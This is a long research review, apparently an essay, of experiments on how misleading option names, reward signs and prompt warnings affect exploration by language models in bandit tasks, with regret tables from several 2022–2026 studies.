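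At the other extreme, correct advice helped much more than misleading advice hurt in a navigation experiment with a neutral control. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested Command A, a Cohere language model, on 96 maps where it had to find a target while seeing only its immediate surroundings. It reached the target in 20% of attempts without advice, 93% with a correct route and 11% with a misleading one. The misleading route lowered its success rate by only about 8 percentage points, mainly because it rarely succeeded without advice. When Command A could see the whole map, its success rate without advice rose to 71%, and a misleading route lowered that by 19 points. Route advice is a more explicit cue than a name, but a similar calculation applies to names. Comparing only the correct and misleading routes would not have shown how much of the difference came from help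 and how much from harm.

### Gemini's exception

With sentiment words, Gemini's average regret was exactly 75 units in all six conditions, as it would be if the model tried every arm once and then stayed with the best. It did the same on the farm, whether the desert was the worst field or the best. Clothing descriptions were the exception. Gemini scored 0.07 when the descriptions suited the climate, which is better than the expected score of any algorithm that ignores labels, but 0.56 when the items were swapped so that the unsuitable garment was the best choice.

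Because these descriptions are useful only in combination with the user's climate, Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on semantic priors as tasks become more complex. The complexity of the scenario can't be the whole explanation, though. The prompt includes the same information about the user when the clothes have other names, and there Gemini scored 0.15 with sentiment words and random strings, and 0.22 with misleading rank words. What seems to matter is the description and the climate together, which give the model a sensible reason to rule out a garment before trying it. (Whether ruling it out is a mistake depends on how often such reasons are right.)

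In the misleading condition, Gemini tried an average of 2.2 of the three garments. Its regret over the last seven turns was 48% of the maximum, close to the 50% it would have had from choosing the middle garment every time. So in many runs Gemini probably gave up on the garment that suited the climate, switched to the middle one and never tried the best one. It did this in the one run whose reasoning the study prints.

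### The first three choices

Austin and colleagues report regret after three turns, which helps separate a model's first guesses from what it learns later. The maximum regret at that point is 150, and a model that has tried each arm once has a regret of 75.

For Qwen3 with rank words in the plain bandit, the figure is 0 when the names are helpful and 147.5 when they are misleading. Each average covers 30 choices, three from each of ten runs. The 0 means that all 30 choices went to the arm called "Highest". The 147.5 is 2.5 below the maximum, a difference of 25 units over the ten runs, so one choice went to the middle arm and the other 29 went to "Highest". In total, Qwen3 followed the label in 59 of 60 early choices. By the third turn of a misleading run, the prompt usually showed that "Highest" had given a reward of 25 twice, and the model chose it again.

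The next table splits Qwen3's regret with misleading names into an early and a late part:

| Misleading names | First three turns (of 150) | Last seven turns (of 350) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank words, plain bandit | 147.5 (98%) | 247.5 (71%) |
| Rank words, farm | 142.5 (95%) | 215 (61%) |
| Rank words, clothing | 147.5 (98%) | 300 (86%) |
| Descriptions, farm | 107.5 (72%) | 30 (9%) |
| Descriptions, clothing | 140 (93%) | 292.5 (84%) |
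| Sentiment words, plain bandit | 100 (67%) | 47.5 (14%) |
| Sentiment words, farm | 90 (60%) | 55 (16%) |
| Sentiment words, clothing | 92.5 (62%) | 77.5 (22%) |
| Each arm once, then the best | 75 (50%) | 0 (0%) |

Misleading farm descriptions drew Qwen3 to the wrong field at first, but it lost very little after the third turn. Misleading clothing descriptions also drew it to the wrong item, and it mostly failed to recover. The final scores of 0.28 and 0.86 therefore reflect a large difference in how well the model corrected itself and a modest one in its initial guesses.

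Averages over ten runs can also combine very different outcomes. OLMo's average score with misleading rank words on the farm is 0.91, but probably no single run scored close to that. OLMo tried an average of 1.1 fields, so only one of the ten runs included a second field. The simplest explanation that fits the totals is that OLMo stayed with the worst field for all ten turns in nine runs, and switched to the best field after one harvest in the tenth.

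### Larger models and more arms

Austin and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the plain bandit and the farm. Each pair again lists the helpful score first and the misleading one second.

| Names | 8 billion weights | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words, plain bandit | 0.01 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Rank words, farm | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.71 |
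| Descriptions, farm | 0.01 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.28 |
| Sentiment words, plain bandit | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.29 |
| Sentiment words, farm | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.29 |
| Random strings, plain bandit | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Random strings, farm | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The smallest model rarely explores, whatever the arms are called. It tries an average of 1.6 arms when their names are random strings, and Austin and colleagues concluded that it was too small for the task. Its high regret under misleading names is weak evidence that smaller models rely more on names, because a model that rarely switches will do badly whenever its first choice is bad.

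There is no clear trend between the two larger models. The 32-billion model did much worse than the 14-billion one with misleading rank words in the plain bandit (0.79 against 0.49), but much better with misleading sentiment words in the clothing scenario (0.34 against 0.64). They are close in most other conditions. A larger model in the same family may not explore better in other bandits either. In *TextBandit* (2025), a test of bandit problems described in ordinary language, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.5%. The larger model kept trying to reason where the test called for a short answer, so some of that gap may come from the format.

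Adding arms makes exploration more expensive, and Austin and colleagues tested this with five arms and rank words. These are the scores for misleading names with three arms and then with five:

| Model | Plain bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.79 → 0.97 | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
| OLMo | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.86 |
| Gemini | 0.27 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.29 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

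Gemini's regret rises in all three scenarios, but so does the baseline. The study doesn't report the five average rewards. If they are evenly spaced between 75 and 25, trying each arm once adds 0 + 12.5 + 25 + 37.5 + 50 = 125 units of regret, or 0.25. On that assumption, Gemini's excess over the baseline barely changes on the farm (from 0.02 to 0.04) or in the clothing scenario (from 0.07 to 0.09), so most of the increase in those two scenarios comes from trying more arms.

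In the plain bandit, the excess grows from 0.12 to 0.35, and Gemini tried an average of only 2.67 of the five arms. This is the study's best evidence that Gemini resists rank words less when they are harder to check, but it is shaky because it probably comes from nine runs or fewer. Ten runs can't average 2.67 arms, because the total would have to be 26.7.

### How much can ten runs establish?

Austin and colleagues call the small number of runs a major limitation. When a score between 0 and 1 averages 0.79 over ten runs, its standard error can be as high as about 0.13 if most runs end near 0 or 1. With the 200 runs per condition that Wang, Ward and Zhang used, the maximum would be about 0.03. The difference between 0.79 and 0.16 is too large to attribute to chance, but many of the smaller differences in the tables could be due to chance.

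The study reports one set of results twice, with different values. For Qwen3 with sentiment words in the plain bandit, the main table gives 0.09 when the words help and 0.29 when they mislead. An appendix that compares ways of presenting the reward history gives 0.27 and 0.35 for apparently the same condition, presumably from another batch of runs with newly drawn adjectives. With helpful adjectives, Qwen3 did better than UCB1 in the main table but considerably worse than UCB1 in the appendix. It is therefore unsettled whether praise helps Qwen3 find the best arm in this scenario.

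The experiments with noisy rewards partly repeat the main experiment and give some reassurance about its results. Austin and colleagues reran the conditions, except for several of Gemini's, with payoffs that varied around their averages with a standard deviation of 6.25 and then 12.5. Across all three noise levels and all three scenarios, Qwen3's score with misleading rank words stayed between 0.70 and 0.90, and OLMo's between 0.79 and 1.00. Gemini's score with misleading clothing descriptions was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.53 at the three noise levels. Qwen3 scored worse with misleading sentiment words than with random strings in all nine comparisons, so the direction of that effect is fairly secure, though its size is not.

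Some of the results with noise also show how much a ten-run average can vary. OLMo's score with misleading farm descriptions went from 0.97 with no noise to 0.65 with a little and back to 0.98 with more. Chance is the more likely explanation, since it is hard to see why only a small amount of noise would help.

### Room to think

Gemini is also hard to compare with the other two models because only Gemini could reason without a limit. To save computing time, Austin and colleagues limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per turn, or roughly 110 words, and warned them in the prompt that exceeding the limit would force an immediate answer. Gemini may have scored better because it is a better model or because it had more room to take into account that "Highest" had given a reward of only 25. Running Gemini with the 150-token limit, or Qwen3 without it, would distinguish these explanations,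 but the study includes neither test.

The 150-token limit can't fully explain the result. Qwen3 explored almost perfectly under the same limit when the arms were named with random strings, so 150 tokens were enough to find the best arm when the names weren't misleading. More reasoning might still have helped it rely on the rewards when a name conflicted with them.

### Stronger models, but without the names

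Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was not the strongest model in its own family, and much more capable models were available by late 2026. No direct replication of the semantic bandit with any model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The broadest recent evidence about names comes from Satla and Nagaraj, who asked 59 versions of language models to choose among labels when any choice was acceptable. The models favoured some labels over others in 79% of tests with ordered labels such as A1, 78% with familiar words and 55% with arbitrary identifiers. These choices earned no rewards, so the study couldn't test whether a model would abandon a favourite label that gave low rewards.

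Researchers who test exploration in newer models often remove the names. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, had 13 models search a grid for a series of linked goals, and replaced every meaningful name with a symbol so that knowledge from pre-training couldn't affect the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory in which a model divides 60 measurements between new protein variants and repeat tests of promising ones, and scrambled the names of the amino acids for the same reason. On their computer-generated data, Opus 4.7 spent 75% of its measurements on repeats and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%, and both ended with a worse choice than a simple scripted rule. Without meaningful names, some recent models did very well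 on the first task but explored poorly on the second, and neither study shows how misleading names would affect them.

Removing names can also have opposite effects that an overall result would hide. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares two methods that use a language model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. When the researchers replaced meaningful names with uninformative labels, Pinductor earned less reward across the environments, while POMDP Coder lost less and did better in some environments. The researchers suggest that removing suggestive names can also remove a misleading expectation, but they had only ten runs per condition and warn that part of the pattern may be noise.

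## Why do rewards sometimes fail to correct a misleading name?

An agent sees an arm's rewards only if it tries the arm. If a name makes a good arm look bad, the agent may never try it and so never learn that the name is misleading. Rewards tend to correct the opposite mistake, because the agent tries a bad arm whose name makes it look good.

### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent starts the misleading version of the semantic bandit expecting 80 from the arm called "Highest", 50 from "Intermediate" and 20 from "Lowest". It always chooses the arm with the highest estimate, and after seeing an arm's real payoff, it replaces its estimate for that arm with that payoff.

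1. The agent tries "Highest", gets 25, and lowers its estimate of that arm to 25.
2. "Intermediate" now has the highest estimate, so the agent tries it and gets the 50 it expected.
3. The estimate for "Lowest" is still 20, so the agent stays with "Intermediate" for the remaining eight turns and never finds the arm that pays 75.

This agent learns correctly from every reward it sees and still ends with a regret of 275 units out of 500, or 0.55.

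Qwen3 and OLMo often did worse because they never got past step 1. The imaginary agent leaves "Highest" because it has an estimate of the next arm's reward, but a rank word doesn't provide any numbers. It suggests only that "Highest" gives a larger reward than the others, which could be true of a reward of 25 if the others give 15 and 5. The prompt doesn't state the range of possible rewards. There is therefore no sign that 25 is low until another arm gives more, and a model that relies on the label has no reason to try another arm.

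The format of the reward history also matters. The summary used in the main experiments lists untried arms with a count of zero. When Austin and colleagues instead gave Qwen3 the raw list of past choices and rewards, its normalised regret with misleading farm descriptions rose from 0.28 to 0.82. With misleading rank words in the plain bandit, it rose from 0.79 to 1.00. A raw list contains only the arms the model has chosen, which may make the others easier to overlook. Qwen3 also did worse with the raw list when the farm task used random strings (0.38, up from 0.15), so names don't explain the whole effect.

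### The tank top

Austin and colleagues print part of Gemini's reasoning from one run of the clothing scenario. The user wants a shirt and lives in a cold climate. The descriptions are misleading, so the flannel shirt gives a reward of 25, the midweight T-shirt 50 and the tank top 75.

| Choice | Results so far | Gemini's reasoning | Item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | Flannel 25 (two tries), T-shirt 50 (four tries) | The tank top is "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, so it is a poor candidate for exploration | T-shirt |
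| Eighth | Flannel 25 (two tries), T-shirt 50 (five tries) | Flannel suits the climate better, so its true average could be higher | Flannel |
| Ninth | Flannel 25 (three tries), T-shirt 50 (five tries) | The tank top is very unlikely to pay well in the cold | T-shirt |

On the eighth choice, Gemini decided to explore but picked the flannel shirt, which it had already tried twice. Retrying it made some sense, because the prompt describes the rewards as random draws and gives only their average. Gemini couldn't see that the shirt had returned exactly 25 both times, and two unlucky draws could have hidden a higher true average. But uncertainty was a much stronger reason to try the tank top, which had no results yet. Gemini relied on the items' descriptions both to treat the flannel shirt's poor results as possible bad luck and to rule out the tank top.

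The imaginary agent above has only the untried-arm problem. Gemini also had a second problem: the description affected how it interpreted rewards it had already seen. It chose the flannel shirt again even after a comparison had shown that 25 was a poor reward.

Gemini also missed some indirect evidence. The T-shirt is less suitable for cold weather than flannel but had given twice the reward, the opposite of what would happen if suitability predicted rewards. An agent that treated the descriptions as a hypothesis could have started to doubt it at this point, and might even have guessed that the least suitable item would give the highest reward. Similarly, trying "Intermediate" once is enough to show that the label "Highest" is false. An agent can therefore use rewards to discredit the name of an untried arm, provided it judges the names as a set rather than one arm at a time.

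The researchers chose this run as an illustration, but Gemini's average regret suggests that it settled for the middle item in many other runs too.

### Negative rewards lead to more exploration

Austin and colleagues also ran the experiment with 100 subtracted from every payoff, so that the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stay the same, so regret has the same meaning and UCB1 still tries each arm once and then stays with the best. They ran both versions again with payoffs a hundred times smaller. The table gives normalised regret with helpful names and then with misleading ones:

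| Model, names and scenario | 75, 50, 25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | −25, −50, −75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rank words, plain bandit | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3, descriptions, clothing | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.05 / 0.61 | 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.46 |
| OLMo, rank words, clothing | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.47 | 0.06 / 0.38 |
| OLMo, random strings, farm | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
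| Gemini, descriptions, clothing | 0.07 / 0.56 | 0.08 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.36 | 0.12 / 0.27 |

With negative rewards, misleading rank words hardly hurt Qwen3 in the plain bandit. Its regret was 0.17, against 0.79 with positive rewards. But helpful rank words no longer helped it either. When "Highest" gave a reward of −25, the best available, Qwen3 still tried the other arms and ended with a regret of 0.15. Negative rewards made the model explore whether or not the name was right.

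Clothing descriptions kept some of their influence. Qwen3 still had a regret of 0.46 when the unsuitable garment was the best choice. Gemini's regret fell by about half, and it tried all three garments in every run, compared with an average of 2.2 when rewards were positive.

To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers varied only the first reward. They forced the model to start with the arm that had the most promising name, set its reward to a value between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded how often the model chose a different arm next. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the switching rate jumped when the reward fell below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with clothing descriptions. The size of the reward had no consistent effect, apart from weak signs of another threshold around 1 that varied by model and scenario.

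### Why would the sign matter?

Austin and colleagues suggest that models learn an expected scale of rewards in pre-training and compare each reward with it. If the rewards in the training text are mostly positive, a negative one looks poor and the model tries another option.

A simpler explanation is that a loss is evidence of a bad arm. If a farmer loses 25 units by planting a field, the farmer would have done better to leave it bare, and may reasonably suspect that another field would do better. But this suspicion also depends on expecting the other fields to lose less. The simpler explanation is therefore a special case of the expected-scale account, in which all that matters is whether a reward is above or below zero.

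An even simpler rule produces much of the pattern without any knowledge of the world. Suppose an agent gives every untried arm a value of 0, chooses the arm with the highest value, and uses names only to break ties. When payoffs are positive, the first arm it tries pays more than 0, so it keeps choosing that arm and scores 0 with helpful names and 1 with misleading ones. When payoffs are negative, each arm pays less than 0, so it tries all three and scores 0.15 with both kinds of names. Qwen3's scores for rank words in the plain bandit were close to these. With positive payoffs it scored 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones, and with negative payoffs it scored 0.15 and 0.17.

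The same effect occurs in conventional reinforcement learning. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates. Lowering all the rewards makes untried actions look good by comparison, which encourages exploration, while raising them encourages the learner to stay with actions it has already tried. The study used value-based deep reinforcement-learning agents, which have no expectations learned from text.

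The zero may have come from the prompt. The prompt template prints an "observed mean" for every arm, including untried ones, and the study doesn't report what value it printed for an arm before the first try. If that value was 0, a model could follow the sign rule just by picking the arm with the largest displayed mean.

Neither of the simpler explanations accounts for all the results. The zero-value rule would leave Qwen3 on its first arm whenever payoffs were positive, but with random strings Qwen3 tried all three arms. Both explanations also imply that a payoff of 0.25 should have the same effect as a payoff of 25, but Qwen3's regret with misleading rank words was lower with the small positive payoffs in all nine combinations of scenario and noise level. This could be because Qwen3 expects rewards on a certain scale, since 0.25 seems low for an arm called "Highest". In the sweep of first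 rewards, size had no steady effect, but the sweep stopped at 2, so it can't be compared directly with payoffs of 25 to 75.

The evidence fits a model that responds strongly to whether a reward is above or below zero and less to its size. Two changes to the prompt would help identify the cause. The first is to print "not yet tried" instead of a number for untried arms. The second is to state that all rewards lie between −100 and 0, which would make −25 a good result. A model that compares rewards with the stated range should then explore less after a payoff of −25, while one that reacts to the minus sign should behave as before.

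### Warnings and instructions to explore

A more practical remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Austin and colleagues added a warning that the names of actions may be misleading and might not correlate with reward. In another condition, they followed the warning with the sentence "Make sure to explore". This table gives regret in units, first with helpful names and then with misleading ones. The maximum regret is 500 units, and trying each arm once adds 75.

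| Model, names and scenario | Original prompt | With warning | With warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rank words, plain bandit | 0 / 395 | 32.5 / 235 | 82.5 / 122.5 |
| Qwen3, descriptions, farm | 50 / 137.5 | 55 / 225 | 87.5 / 132.5 |
| Qwen3, descriptions, clothing | 22.5 / 432.5 | 27.5 / 395 | 77.5 / 250 |
| Qwen3, random strings, plain bandit | 80 | 117.5 | 77.5 |
| OLMo, rank words, clothing | 0 / 500 | 85 / 432.5 | 80 / 125 |
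| OLMo, random strings, farm | 237.5 | 220 | 77.5 |
| Gemini, descriptions, clothing | 35 / 277.5 | 58.3 / 90 | 80 / 125 |

For Qwen3 with misleading rank words in the plain bandit, the warning cut regret from 395 to 235, and the added instruction cut it to 122.5. Both additions raised regret when the names were helpful, because the model gave up some of its good first guesses to check the other arms.

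The instruction had a much larger effect than the warning on Qwen3 and OLMo. A model that has read the warning still has to work out that it should try the arms with unpromising names, whereas the instruction is explicit about what to do. Even with both, Qwen3 tried an average of only 2.5 of the three garments, so in some runs it left at least one untried.

For Gemini, the warning alone worked better than the warning combined with "Make sure to explore", an instruction that doesn't specify when to stop. With both, Gemini had tried every garment by the third turn, but then lost another 50 units over the last seven turns by going back to garments that earlier turns had shown to be worse.

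In one case, the warning appears to have increased regret. When "Arid Desert" was the best field, Qwen3's regret rose from 137.5 to 225. But each condition had only ten runs, and two runs that never left "Productive Grassland" would account for nearly all of the extra regret and for the drop in the average number of fields tried, from 2.9 to 2.6. The warning also raised Qwen3's regret with random strings from 80 to 117.5 in the plain bandit, where there was no misleading name to warn about. Changes of this size could be due to chance or a general effect of a longer prompt.

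### Getting stuck without a misleading name

OLMo often gets stuck even when the arms have random strings as names. It tried an average of only 1.4 arms on the farm and 1.2 in the clothing scenario, where it scored 0.47. It tried 2.5 when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem. The instruction to explore cut its regret on the farm from 237.5 to 77.5, so OLMo could explore but usually didn't without a cue in the prompt. Qwen3 explores well with random strings, so the misleading name accounts for more of its failure than of OLMo's.

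An arm's position can have the same effect as a name. When Planet X and Planet Y were equally good in Wang, Ward and Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 changed planets after only 3% of failures at the least random setting, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on 95% to 98% of turns. That isn't clear evidence of learning, because the better planet was always X, which the models tended to visit first anyway. Its position worked like a helpful name, and the test needed a version with Y as the better planet.

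The researchers explained the pattern with a standard learning model from psychology. Each planet starts with a value V of 0, and each visit moves its value part of the way towards the reward r:

$$V \leftarrow V + A\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate A was low, between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets, and the language models nearly always chose the planet with the higher value. Rewards in this game are never negative, so a visited planet's value can't fall below that of an unvisited one, and after a single success it stays above 0. A negative reward would push it below 0 at once. This is the same zero-value rule, derived from different language models in a task without meaningful names. The fit isn't perfect, because the estimate of how strictly the language models follow the values is at the upper limit the researchers set. A tendency to repeat the last choice, which the learning model leaves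 out, might explain part of the behaviour.

Early luck can mislead a model just as a name or a position can. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, A or B, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly chose A either almost every time or almost never, usually settling within a few rounds. The two agents are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions each, the standard error of the difference between them would be 14 percentage points, larger than the real gap of 10. The models' mistake was therefore settling so early on so little evidence, not necessarily picking the worse agent. In the study's more complex tasks, prompting models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than choosing at random, so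 the success of "Make sure to explore" with three arms may not carry over to harder problems.

A meaningless name can also become misleading during a task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill 40 jobs with applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. All the groups were equally likely to succeed. After early successes, the models began to reserve certain kinds of job for certain groups. They did this more than human participants did, and newer and larger models did it more than older and smaller ones. Measuring regret would not detect this, because every choice is equally good on average.

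Lower rewards increased exploration here too. When only one hire in ten succeeded, GPT-4o's choices were close to random. A failure in this task pays 0, not a negative amount, so repeated zeros can be enough to make a model try other options. General appeals to fairness had limited effects. A bonus for variety worked much better. It added 1 point for the first hire from a group in a given type of job, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Like the uncertainty bonus in UCB1, it makes rarely chosen options more attractive.

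### Knowing what to do and not doing it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) examined why models explore so little. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2 on buttons labelled with colours and identified three separate problems.

The most widespread failure was greediness, or choosing the best button found so far and ignoring the rest. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the two larger models tried about 65% of the buttons and the smallest tried 40%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after the first ten turns. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25% of the buttons.

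The second problem was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history, regardless of its rewards. The researchers tested this by adding up to 100 repetitions of one action to the history. The model with 2 billion weights chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the one with 27 billion chose it 14% of the time. In a small model, this bias could strengthen the effect of a misleading name, because each choice of "Highest" adds another "Highest" to the history.

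The third was a gap between knowing and doing. The researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and then act on the result. By the paper's count, it identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. But in 58% of all turns, it identified that button correctly and then chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. It followed its own calculation in only about 22%. Gemini's behaviour with the shirts is somewhat similar, since it repeatedly mentions the need to test unknown options but never tests the only one. Unlike the button colours, however, the tank top's description gave Gemini a reason to avoid that option.

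The Gemma2 models performed much better when a program made them try every button at the start. They could use the evidence once they had it, but their main weakness was collecting it. Making an agent try every option would also guarantee that it sees the reward behind a misleading name, although Austin and colleagues didn't test this. It might not have fully corrected Gemini, which went back to the flannel shirt after a better item had already given twice the reward.

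Training on bandit problems gives mixed results. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma2 model with reinforcement learning, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with five numbered arms and found that average regret fell while the models became greedier. Over a 300-turn run, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the arm with the best average so far on 65% of turns before training and 97% after being rewarded for imitating UCB.

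That trained model usually wrote out its own version of the UCB formula, with a crucial difference. In the study's UCB algorithm, the bonus for an arm depends on log(t), where t is the total number of turns, so it keeps growing while the agent neglects the arm. In the model's version, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has chosen that arm:

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

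With the study's constant of 0.5, an arm that the agent has tried once has a bonus of 0.42 for the rest of the run. Under UCB, its bonus would be 0.99 by turn 50 and 1.19 by turn 300. The agent can therefore permanently abandon an arm after an unlucky first result, even though the arm's name is only a number. In six of 64 runs, the trained model never chose the best arm after turn 150, compared with three for UCB, 16 for Greedy and none for the untrained model. These counts are too small to show that the trained model is less reliable than UCB, but a lower average regret doesn't guarantee that a model will return to an arm it has abandoned.

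## Where do a model's expectations about names come from?

The usual explanation is that a language model learns these expectations from its training text. Austin and colleagues attribute the biases in their semantic bandit to word co-occurrence, or how often words appear near each other in that text. Their experiments use already trained models and record only what the models choose and write, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

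### From training text to a choice

The explanation has four steps:

1. Training text mentions a word near descriptions of outcomes. For example, deserts come up in passages about drought and failed crops.
2. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word. Linking "desert" with poor harvests makes such passages easier to predict, so the weights come to encode the link.
3. A prompt names a field "Arid Desert", which activates the link.
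4. The link makes the model less likely to choose that field.

A bandit experiment records only the name in the prompt and the choice in the reply. The process that links them could differ from one kind of name to another.

Expectations based on rank words depend least on the training text, because a model that understands "Highest" doesn't need to have seen it near good outcomes. Plenty of text pairs the word with bad ones, such as death tolls and unemployment. Researchers could test how a model uses the word by changing the goal to minimising a penalty. The model should switch to "Lowest" if it treats the name as a statement about the option, but stay with "Highest" if it simply favours the word.

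Austin and colleagues took their sentiment words from a list made for sentiment analysis, the automatic rating of text as positive or negative. These words don't describe rewards. If a model favors an option called "Phenomenal", it is probably because people use the word for all kinds of things they were glad to have chosen. A model that relies on such connotations should prefer a field called "Delightful" to one called "Muddy", even though muddy soil can be fertile.

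If a model's expectations come from world knowledge, they should change with the scenario. If the farmer were installing solar panels, "Arid Desert" would become the most promising site, and a model that still avoided it would be responding to the tone of the words. The clothing experiments come close to testing this, because a fixed preference for certain garments would help in one climate and hurt in the other. All three models did better than UCB1 when the suitable garment had the highest reward, so their expectations probably depended on both the garment and the weather.

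### Names that match options to situations

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) turned text classification into a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the best arm depends on a situation the agent sees before choosing. In one task, the model reads a bank customer's message, answers with one of 77 class names, and then learns only whether the answer was right. The real names are strong hints, since a message about a failed transfer probably belongs under "declined transfer". In a second version of the task, the researchers replaced every name with a string such as "label5".

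The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on separate test messages, before any feedback and after 5,000 or 10,000 rounds. In the last column, the prompt also starts with one correct example for each label.

| Task and number of classes | Real names | Meaningless labels | Meaningless labels, one example each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77) | 6.2% → 72.2% | 1.6% → 20.8% | 31.6% → 68.0% |
| CLINC150 (150) | 15.4% → 83.8% | 1.2% → 13.4% | 8.0% → 71.2% |
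| NLU (68) | 20.8% → 74.8% | 1.0% → 56.4% | 18.2% → 70.6% |
| TREC-fine (50) | 14.4% → 70.4% | 1.0% → 53.2% | 0.2% → 46.2% |
| TREC (6) | 44.0% → 80.6% | 12.4% → 88.6% | 20.0% → 89.0% |

On Banking77, which has 77 classes, the model starts at about chance (1.3%) when the labels are meaningless. Real names raise the accuracy of its first guesses by less than five percentage points, but raise its final accuracy by more than 50.

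The small head start matters because, in the method behind these figures, the prompt includes a random tenth of the model's past correct answers and none of its wrong ones. A model guessing at random among 150 labels would be right about 67 times in 10,000 rounds, so the prompt would contain about seven correct answers at the end, too few to learn 150 labels. With real names, the model succeeds sooner, and each name also indicates which other messages belong to that class.

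One example per label can provide much of the benefit of a meaningful name. On Banking77, adding these examples closed 92% of the gap in final accuracy between meaningless labels and real names. With only six classes, random guesses succeed often enough that the names gave no lasting advantage, and Qwen ended up doing better without them. How much a meaningful name helps therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to find the right option by trial and error.

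Monea and colleagues write that one example per label brings every task and model close to the result of a prompt full of correct examples. Their detailed figures include an exception on TREC-fine, where Llama 3.1 8B finished at 3.6% with one example per label and 25.8% without those examples. The full set of correct examples gave 61.2%.

When the labels meant nothing, the models didn't improve at all without rewards. With real names, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 17.2% to 30.8% without any feedback. On CLINC150, it rose from 24.6% to 44.8% even when the feedback was reversed, so that the prompt marked right answers as wrong. The paper calls the gains from missing or reversed rewards negligible, which seems inconsistent with these numbers. Plausibly, accuracy rose because the model's earlier answers show what the class names look like, and the model can match new messages to similar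 names by meaning.

The models learned poorly from their mistakes. Llama reached 64.8% accuracy on Banking77 when the prompt kept only its correct answers, but 18.4% when it kept the wrong ones too. A model misled by an option's name has to correct its expectation from bad results, so this weakness could help the expectation persist. But the models answered without reasoning in writing, and such reasoning might have helped them learn from their failures.

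These names indicate which situation an option fits, not which option gives higher rewards in general. The study is good evidence that models use the meaning of names and can learn without it, but it doesn't explain why a model would prefer an option named "Phenomenal".

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Researchers were studying the meaning of labels before anyone built a semantic bandit. In a typical experiment, the prompt shows film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and asks the model to label a new one. The model doesn't have to explore, because the prompt supplies an answer for every example. A bandit tests both whether a model gathers evidence against a name and whether it follows that evidence, while this kind of experiment tests only the second.

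Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, randomly assigned labels to the examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell by no more than about five points for nearly all of the 12 models they tested. Using random English words as the labels lowered accuracy by another 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly from the text. Apparently, the examples helped by showing the available labels and the format of an answer, and the models already associated glowing reviews with the word "positive".

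Random labels follow no rule, so they can't show whether a model could learn a rule that contradicts a word's meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this by flipping every label in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would score close to 0%. Small models stayed near or above 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Larger models also did better when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels.

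A theoretical paper, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), attributes the pattern to the number of features a model uses. Small models concentrate on the most important features, while large models cover more of them and are therefore more easily swayed by the prompt. This would explain both why large models follow flipped labels and why noisy labels distract them.

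### Do newer models override a label's meaning?

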